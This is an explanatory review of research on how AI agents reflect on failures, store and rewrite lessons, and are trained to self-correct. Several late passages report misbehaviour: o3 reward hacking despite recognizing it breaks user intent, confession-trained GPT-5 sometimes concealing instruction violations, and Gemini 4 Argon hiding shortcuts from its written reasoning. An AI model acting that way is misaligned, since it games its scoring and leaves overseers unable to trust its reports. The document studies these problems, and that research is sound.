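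With the lesson in the prompt, the models chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the prompt contained an irrelevant note. The lesson gave the model no new evidence, because the record already included everything the lesson was based on. Qwen 3.8 Max chose the worse tool 39.1% of the time, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never did. In one lesson, Opus wrote that a single failure was expected at that tool's success rate and was not evidence that the choice was wrong.

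The instructions for writing lessons probably contributed. After a failure, ReasoningBank prompts the model to consider why the attempt failed and how to prevent another failure, which presupposes that something was wrong with the attempt. Nakayashiki also tried a neutral instruction, the same for successes and failures, that let the model write that nothing needed to change. This reduced the rate from 11.6% to 3.1%. But every failure in the test was due to bad luck, so the study doesn't show whether the neutral instruction would also cause models to overlook failures that required a change.

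Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, examined how lessons affect longer tasks. Their DeepSeek-V4-flash agent worked in simulated worlds and with software tools. Across five memory methods, they collected 355 failures on tasks the agent had solved in all three runs without memory. A language model judged that the agent had failed by following a saved item in 184 cases (52%). In 70 of these, the item was wrong. In most of the rest, the agent had applied a valid item in the wrong situation, misused it, or overlooked a better one.

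Saved lessons still helped on balance. Short lessons of the kind described above raised the agent's average score from 79.5 to 87.0. With these lessons, the agent failed on 6.5% of the tasks it usually solved without memory, compared with 9.7% when Lee and colleagues ran it again without memory.

*Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (2026) also reports lasting benefits when an agent repairs a mistake and saves the lesson. When the agent met the same task again, 76.9% of the repairs still worked, and 67.3% did on a third encounter, compared with 52.4% and 42.9% for an agent that only retried. These tests repeated the same tasks, which is the easiest case for a saved lesson. According to *When Should Agents Remember?* (2026), a lesson that improves results on its original task can still harm results on others.

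A lesson can also become false after the agent saves it. *Experience Rot* (2026) describes tests of six models on tasks in which a tool had changed since the agent last used it. Agents that relied on their own earlier work succeeded 46% of the time. When researchers replaced that work with a handwritten history in which the agent had read back the saved result to confirm it, success rose to 88%. Agents given this history copied the check, and 84% read back their first change, compared with 30% of those relying on their own work. An agent therefore also carries forward its habit of checking or not checking.

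### How rewriting erases detail

As lessons accumulate, some systems have a model condense them into notes. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* warns that every round of summarizing drops details that come up rarely, even vital ones. An instruction never to call the production database directly might survive the first summary but be gone by the third. The remaining notes tend to be general advice that would fit almost any task, so a specific lesson can turn into boilerplate after it is saved.

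Zhang and colleagues observed an extreme case with Dynamic Cheatsheet, a method that had the model rewrite all its notes after each task. After 60 steps, the notes were 18,282 tokens long and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step, the model cut the notes to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%. The agent's accuracy without notes was 63.7%, so the short version was apparently misleading as well as incomplete.

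Their alternative stores each lesson as a separate item with an identifier and a count of how often the agent has found it helpful or harmful. The model proposes small additions, and ordinary code merges them into the list and removes duplicates, so a poor update can't erase the other lessons. On AppWorld, a test of tasks across everyday apps, this method raised DeepSeek-V3.1's average score from 42.4% to 59.5% without access to correct answers, compared with 51.9% for Dynamic Cheatsheet.

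Details that a model leaves out of a lesson stay lost even if it never rewrites the lesson. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) reports 43.2% accuracy when a model kept rewriting its lessons and 50.0% when it only added new ones. Accuracy was 76.6% when the model had the full records of past attempts and no lessons. Most of the loss in that test therefore came from turning the records into lessons, rather than from rewriting the lessons later.

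### Linking lessons to the evidence

Keeping the records makes it possible to check a lesson against them. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* discusses a proposal to require a citation for every lesson, so that an agent could save "this service is unreliable" only if it pointed to, say, three specific failures. A person could then judge whether those failures support the claim. The lesson could still be false, because the agent may have cited three unusual cases and ignored a hundred successes.

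Lee and colleagues built a system of this kind, WikiTrace, which links each lesson to a summary and the complete record of the attempt it came from. The agent is prompted to open the summary or record when a lesson lacks detail, conflicts with another lesson, or comes from a failed attempt. Compared with the same lessons without links, WikiTrace raised the average score from 87.0 to 90.2 and lowered the failure rate from 6.5% to 4.5% on tasks the agent usually solved without memory. It cost 17% more per task to run.

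In one Minecraft crafting task, a lesson from a failed attempt ruled out a method that another lesson recommended. The agent without links followed the wrong lesson and failed. The agent with links opened the record of the successful attempt, saw that the method had worked, and used it.

The agent did not check every lesson. In the simulated worlds, it opened a source in 22% of runs on easy tasks and 44% on hard ones. According to language-model judges, what it found changed its plan in 43% of those runs. Linked lessons had their largest advantage over unlinked ones, 17.3 points, when an action had failed and the agent searched past attempts for a specific fact. The advantage was only 3.4 points for routine checks made when nothing had gone wrong.

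## What makes reflections specific and useful

Agents made better use of saved lessons when they could check them against the record of an earlier attempt. Besides supplying such evidence, developers can change the question they ask the model or reward useful reflections during training. Most tests of these remedies score the revised answer and not the reflection, so they are better evidence of whether reflection helped than of whether its wording became more specific.

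### Specific and generic feedback

In 2023, Madaan and colleagues tested how much the specificity of feedback matters in Self-Refine. Normally, the model writes specific, actionable feedback on its draft and then revises it. They compared this with prompting the model for generic feedback and with having it revise without any feedback. For a slow program, a specific comment might be "Avoid repeated calculations in the for loop", and a generic one "Improve the efficiency of the code".

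| Task and model | First draft | Revised without feedback | Generic feedback | Specific feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding up code, ChatGPT | 23.9 | 24.8 | 26.0 | 27.5 |
| Inventing acronyms, GPT-3.5 | 41.6 | 48.0 | 54.0 | 56.4 |
| Reversing a review's sentiment, ChatGPT | 11.4 | 0 | 31.2 | 43.2 |

Specific feedback did best on all three tasks, but its lead over generic feedback was large only for sentiment. On code, where the score is the percentage of programs the model sped up, revising without feedback scored 0.9 points higher than the first draft. Generic feedback scored 1.2 points higher than revising without feedback, and specific feedback scored 1.5 points higher than generic. On the other two tasks, the score is how often judges preferred a text to an alternative, so it depends on the alternative. This may be why revising without feedback scored 0 on sentiment when the first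 draft scored 11.4.

A model can be specific more easily when the task gives it something definite to look for. Madaan and colleagues also had models write a sentence that included 20 to 30 given concepts. A model only has to compare the sentence with the list to find a missing concept. The average score across three models rose from 29.0 to 49.7 in three rounds, with more than half of the gain in the first.

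On mathematics, where ChatGPT approved nearly every solution, Self-Refine added at most 0.2 points. The gain exceeded 5 points when an outside source identified the wrong answers. The models could evidently improve some of their solutions when told which ones to revise.

### Asking for errors

Asking a model to find errors can lead it to object to sound work. *Self-Reflection Outcome is Sensitive to Prompt Construction* (Liu, AlDahoul and colleagues, 2024) measured this with Llama 3 8B, a small model. The researchers took four review prompts from earlier studies, including one that Li and colleagues used in *When Hindsight is Not 20/20*, and wrote a milder version of each. The model answered 1,000 multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, got 64.4% right, and then reviewed its answers with each prompt.

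The table gives percentages. The middle column follows from the other two if every right answer the model rejected became a wrong one.

| Review prompt | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers fixed | Accuracy after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the problem with the response? | 18.9 | 16 | 57.8 |
| Verify that the response is correct | 7.6 | 11 | 63.5 |
| Is it wrong, and if so, what is wrong? | 40.4 | 25 | 47.4 |
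| Is it correct, and if so, what is correct? | 29.8 | 24 | 53.6 |
| Review and critique the response | 23.4 | 18 | 55.6 |
| Review and appraise the response | 21.3 | 19 | 57.5 |
| Examine it to identify any errors | 32.5 | 27 | 53.2 |
| Examine it | 27.3 | 21 | 54.3 |

All eight prompts lowered accuracy, but the milder one in each pair lowered it less. The first prompt presupposes an error, since it gives the model no natural way to answer that there is no problem. When a request to verify the response replaced it, the model rejected right answers less than half as often, but it also fixed fewer wrong ones.

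In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues measured how often the model flagged wrong answers, whether or not it then fixed them. When prompted to find mistakes, the model flagged 37.3% of its wrong answers and 17.0% of its right ones. When prompted to verify correctness, it flagged 4.0% of the wrong answers and 0.3% of the right ones. These rates give a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.6 for the first prompt and 1.0 for the second, though the second value is uncertain because it rests on only about two false alarms. The wording therefore mainly changed how readily the model flagged answers, and there is no sign that looking for mistakes made it better at recognizing them.

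In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the model flagged wrong answers at least twice as often as right ones, both when prompted to find mistakes and when prompted to verify. These results don't support their conclusion that language models can't distinguish right responses from wrong ones. But the signal was too weak to make revision worthwhile, especially when most first answers were right. On grade-school word problems, accuracy fell from 82.5% to 64.3% with the prompt to find mistakes, and was 82.6% with the prompt to verify.

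They also tried a balanced prompt that told the model both to verify its answer and to look for mistakes. Accuracy rose from 64.1% to 65.2% on the academic questions but fell from 82.5% to 81.3% on the word problems. For this model, careful wording mostly kept a review from doing harm.

Worked examples can also shape a review. *Error Reflection Prompting* (Li, Yraola and colleagues, 2025) puts a wrong answer, an explanation of its error and the right answer into the prompt, and reports better reasoning than with ordinary step-by-step prompting. Such an example shows the model what a diagnosis looks like, whereas the example in Self-Refine's mathematics prompt ended with a statement that the code looked good. But if every example contains an error, the model may learn to expect one. Checking this would require testing the method on answers that are already right.

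### Asking a direct question

A direct question gives the model a standard to check work against, while an open request for review leaves it to decide what to check. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, used a direct question in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (June 2025). Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. After OpenAI's reasoning model o3 had done this, METR asked it whether its solution adhered to the user's intentions, and it answered no in all ten cases.

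o3 could therefore recognize the problem when asked about it, and inability can't explain why it had gone ahead. A general review might have missed the problem, because a solution that exploits the scoring can still run without errors and score well. "Does it work?" and "Is this what the user wanted?" have different answers in such a case.

All ten answers followed cheating, so they don't provide a false-alarm rate. A model might also say no after honest work if it took the question as an accusation. To rule this out, METR would have had to ask the same question about legitimate solutions.

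Direct questions also work only for faults that someone has thought of. In Epoch AI's test of GPT-6 Astra, described earlier, it would have helped to ask how many runs failed because they ran out of tokens, but probably only someone who already suspected the token budget would have asked that.

### Replacing the review with a program

Fan Huang responded to the boilerplate in the ReFlect pilot by removing self-review. In the final version, ordinary code checks each problem for features such as a table, a set of inference rules or a request for a software patch, then sends the problem to one of seven tools. The language model writes programs, plans or answers within a tool, but never assesses its own work in prose.

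One competition problem from 2022 illustrates the process. The task is to write the repeating decimals 0.abcdabcd… as fractions over 9,999, reduce them to lowest terms, count the different numerators, and give the remainder when that count is divided by 1,000. Qwen2.5-72B answered 0 with three prompting methods, including Self-Refine, because it used a formula that counts only some of the numerators. In an earlier version of the tool system, the same model wrote three short programs. Two listed every fraction and printed 392, the right answer. The third reduced the fractions incorrectly and printed 776. The system chose 392 by majority vote.

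Huang tested the final system on 50 problems in each of the six domains. The table averages the results over six models: Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen2.5-72B, GPT-4o and gpt-4o-mini from 2024, and Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 2025. "Direct" means a single pass of step-by-step reasoning.

| Domain | What the system adds | Direct | With tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFRED, household planning | A program that tracks the state of the household and rejects impossible actions | 1.4 | 38.8 |
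| ProofWriter, logical deduction | A program that applies inference rules, with the model as a fallback | 50.3 | 72.3 |
| AIME, competition mathematics | Python programs written by the model, run three times with a vote | 6.7 | 28.0 |
| FinQA, financial calculations | The same | 79.3 | 81.3 |
| QASPER, scientific papers | A search for relevant passages | 9.2 | 9.9 |
| SWE-bench Lite, software repair | A check of the patch's format, with retries | 0 | 84.0 |

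The state tracker helped most among the five domains scored for correctness. It is a 212-line Python program that tests whether each action in a plan is possible, such as whether the agent has picked up an object before putting it down. If a plan fails the test, the model gets up to two more attempts. The tracker's objection therefore comes from a rule and applies to a particular action, which is what Qwen's stock checklists lacked.

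The logic program accounts for less of the gain on ProofWriter than it appears to in the table. It returned an answer for only nine of the 50 problems, all correct, and the model answered the rest. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained 62 points, or 31 problems, so the model itself must have answered at least 22 of those. Claude's direct score was 34%, compared with Qwen's 78%, and may have been low because of the prompt or the answer format rather than its ability to reason. Tools also lowered Qwen's score by 10 points on ProofWriter and 8 on FinQA.

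A patch gets full marks on the SWE-bench score if it is in the right format, targets code files, and adds Python lines that a parser can read, even if it doesn't fix the bug. Huang ran no tests on the patched software. The system's tool makes the model retry until its output is in patch format, so the score largely reflects the format the tool enforces. The other methods scored 0 because the models wrote prose instead of a patch.

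#### What the tools cost

Huang compared accuracy with token cost for Llama and Qwen. The table's results for most methods are averages over three runs, while the result for the full system comes from one run on a different service.

| Method | Tokens per problem | Accuracy | Cost of 100 right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2,001 | 26.9% | $0.66 |
| Self-Refine, three rounds | 8,361 | 27.2% | $2.74 |
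| Reflexion, three attempts | 32,062 | 27.8% | $10.26 |
| Tools, without those for ALFRED and SWE-bench | 2,939 | 28.9% | $0.91 |
| All tools | 1,993 | 48.8% | $0.36 |

Self-Refine used about four times as many tokens as direct prompting, and Reflexion used 16 times as many, but each gained less than one point. The full system appears to use fewer tokens and be far more accurate, but its 48.8% score counts well-formed patches as correct answers. These patches account for almost 14 of the 20 points separating the last two rows. Without SWE-bench, the two models averaged about 42% with all the tools and 33% with direct prompting.

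If the patches earn no credit, the saving shrinks, but 100 right answers at the same token count would still cost less than with direct prompting, at about $0.51. The token count is uncertain because Huang attributes it partly to a household tool that makes no calls to the model, but elsewhere describes the model proposing five plans for each household problem.

A program can also make the same mistake every time. Huang ran an earlier version, which used Python for AIME and FinQA, three times on the same problems. Of the problems it got wrong in all three runs, it gave the same wrong answer each time on 30.6% with Llama and 25.3% with Qwen, compared with about 21% for direct prompting and 9% to 11% for Reflexion. Running code shows what the code outputs, but the model may have misunderstood the problem before writing it.

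### Testing what a reflection proposes

Outside evidence doesn't have to replace written reflection. GEPA, a method that Agrawal, Tan and colleagues introduced in *GEPA* (2025), uses reflections to improve the prompt of a system built from language models. It works as follows:

1. A program picks a prompt from a pool of candidates and runs the system on a few training tasks.
2. It collects the record of each run, the score, and any explanation from the scorer, such as a compiler's error message.
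3. A language model reads this material, writes a diagnosis in prose, and proposes a new prompt.
4. The program runs the new prompt on the same tasks. If the score improves, it tests the prompt on a larger set and adds it to the pool.

The last step protects the system from boilerplate and false diagnoses. If a reflection leads to a prompt that is no better, the program discards the prompt, and the mistake wastes only a few runs. A Reflexion agent, by contrast, stores its lesson without first testing whether it helps.

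Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO, described earlier, which changes the model's weights rather than the prompt. GEPA scored higher on average, with a lead of up to 20 percentage points on one task, and needed up to 35 times fewer runs. A plausible reason is that GRPO learns only from a run's score, such as 0, while GEPA learns from the record of the run, which may contain the exact rule that the answer broke.

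These results measure how well the surviving prompts perform, not how many of the reflections were correct. GEPA can work despite many bad diagnoses as long as some are good. It also needs tasks with a reliable score, and a prompt that scores well on those tasks may not suit others.

### Why imitating corrections teaches little

To teach a model to correct itself, developers could instead collect cases in which it gave a wrong answer and then a right one, and train it to reproduce them. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues at Google DeepMind found two problems with this approach.

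When a model is trained on examples of corrected answers, the examples contain the mistakes it made before training. After training, it makes somewhat different mistakes and has no examples of how to correct those. The first and second answers in an example also usually share most of their text, so the model can reproduce most of the second by copying the first. It then learns to make small edits or none. In experiments, models trained this way often barely changed their answers.

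Ordinary reinforcement learning can also fail to teach a model to correct its mistakes. If a program rewards the model whenever its second answer is right, the model can earn that reward by getting the first answer right and repeating it.

The authors' method, SCoRe, has two stages. In the first, the model learns to improve its second answer while a penalty keeps its first answers close to those of the original model. In the second stage, both answers earn rewards, and the second also earns a bonus for improvement. If r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward for the second answer is:

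r₂ + α × (r₂ − r₁)

Here α is a positive number that sets the size of the bonus. Repeating a right answer gets a reward of 1, and correcting a wrong one gets 1 + α. Replacing a right answer with a wrong one gets −α, which is worse than the 0 for leaving a wrong answer wrong.

The table shows results for Gemini 1.5 Flash, a 2024 model, on a set of competition mathematics problems. All figures are percentages of the whole set.

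| Training | First answer right | Second answer right | Changed from wrong to right | Changed from right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6 | 41.4 | 4.6 | 15.8 |
| Imitating corrections | 52.4 | 54.2 | 5.4 | 3.6 |
| SCoRe | 60.0 | 64.4 | 5.8 | 1.4 |

Before training, a second attempt lowered the model's accuracy by 11.2 points. After SCoRe, it raised accuracy by 4.4 points, a change reported as a 15.6-point improvement in self-correction. But 14.4 of those points came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones, and only 1.2 from fixing more wrong answers, so SCoRe mainly taught the model when to leave an answer alone. The method scores a second solution, not a separate written critique, so it doesn't test whether the model can explain what it got wrong.

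### Rewarding the reflection itself

*Reflect, Retry, Reward* (Bensal, Jamil and colleagues, 2025) trained models by rewarding their written reflections. When a model failed a task, it wrote a reflection and tried again with the reflection in its context. If the retry succeeded, GRPO made the reflection's tokens more likely. The retry's tokens earned no reward, which encouraged the model to learn to write useful advice rather than memorize answers.

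The tasks were calling software functions correctly and combining given numbers into an equation that reaches a target. Accuracy rose by up to 18.1% on the first and 34.7% on the second. Trained models with 1.5 billion to 7 billion parameters did better than untrained models ten times as large from the same families. Their first attempts also improved, although training never directly rewarded those attempts. Their reflections became shorter and clearer.

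A program had to identify the failures, so these results don't show whether the models could tell when to reflect. The reward also depends on whether the next attempt succeeds, not on whether the reflection is true. For example, the false claim that 18 does not divide 252 would earn a reward, because removing 18 from the list happens to give the right count.

#### Training on successful and failed reflections

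In *ReflectEvo*, Li, Dong and colleagues (2025) had small models produce their own training data. Each model answered questions from 17 datasets, and a program compared the answers with the correct ones. For every wrong answer, the same model wrote reflections meant to verify the solution, locate the error and plan a correction, then answered again. The collection contains about 460,000 reflections, but only 13.93% of the second answers in it were right.

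The researchers tried several ways of training on this material. One was to train the model to imitate the reflections and answers that had succeeded. Another was to show it pairs of reflections on the same wrong answer, only one of which had led to a right answer, and train it to prefer that one. The table shows the percentage of questions Llama 3 8B answered correctly. All columns after the first include a second attempt at the questions it got wrong.

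| Test | First answer | Retry without reflection | Reflection, untrained | Trained by imitation | Trained on pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LogiQA, logic | 30.2 | 38.8 | 36.2 | 43.8 | 41.8 |
| MATH | 14.4 | 15.0 | 16.0 | 23.6 | 15.2 |
| MBPP, programming | 28.4 | 44.0 | 45.8 | 29.6 | 48.8 |
| BIG-bench, mixed reasoning | 38.2 | 52.4 | 51.0 | 71.2 | 63.0 |

Without training, reflecting before the retry did about as well as just trying again. Training by imitation helped greatly on BIG-bench, but on programming it cut the benefit of a second attempt from 17.4 points to 1.2. One would expect this if the model had learned to repeat its program with small edits, but the researchers didn't measure how much the programs changed. Results from training on pairs were more consistent, falling below the untrained model's only on MATH.

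The model revised only answers that a program had marked wrong, so these scores couldn't fall, as in the 2023 experiments that stopped at the correct answer. The best LogiQA result, 49.4%, came from a version that learned reflection and revision in separate stages. LogiQA questions have four options, so picking at random among the other three would have raised accuracy from 30.2% to about 53.5%. The training improved on the untrained model's retries, but this result is weak evidence that the reflections diagnosed the errors.

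Li and colleagues also let the untrained model decide which LogiQA answers needed revision. Accuracy with imitation training fell from 43.8% to 32.8%, most of the way back to the first-answer score. Accuracy with the other three training methods changed by less than two points, so the methods differed considerably in how much they depended on outside verdicts.

The skill didn't transfer reliably either. Training on reflections about BIG-bench raised the LogiQA score to 52.0%, higher than any score from training on reflections about LogiQA itself. But models trained on reflections about logic, mathematics or BIG-bench scored only 28.8% to 36.2% on programming after a retry, compared with 45.8% for the untrained model.

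The researchers had GPT-4o label the reflections, and people then corrected the labels. Reflections named calculation errors more often in mathematics than elsewhere, and named misread context more often in questions about a conversation. The researchers take this as a sign that the reflections were tailored to the task rather than superficial. But the instructions had listed these kinds of error, and a model could pick one that is common in mathematics without finding the faulty line.

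### Rewarding honest reports

*How confessions can keep language models honest* (December 2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking that OpenAI trained to report its own failures, whether or not the report leads to a better answer. After answering, the model writes a separate "confession" that lists the instructions it was supposed to follow, states whether it followed each one, and mentions any uncertainty. The confession's fixed questions direct the model to particular requirements, much as METR's question did for o3.

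A second model grades the confession only for honesty, and this grade does not affect the reward for the answer. A model that cheats and admits it therefore keeps the reward for its answer and is also rewarded for the admission. If admitting it reduced the reward for the answer, the model would have a reason to write boilerplate approval of its own answer.

In tests designed to provoke bad behavior, OpenAI found that the model broke an instruction and didn't confess at an average rate of 4.4%. This appears to be a share of all cases, including those with no violation, so the share of violations that went unreported would be higher. If the model had broken an instruction in 20% of cases, for example, it would have concealed or missed 22% of its violations.

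Confessions work best when the model knows what it did. If it believes a wrong answer, it can honestly report that it followed the instruction to be accurate. Confessing doesn't give the model the missing knowledge, and a confession written after the answer can't prevent a fault in that answer. But a developer can use the confession to decide whether to reject or inspect the answer.

Training that punishes admissions can make a model's writing a less reliable guide to its behavior. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a training run in which Google mistakenly applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, while the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who judged the run by what the model wrote would have overestimated the improvement.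 Google gives the incident as an example of why it does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.
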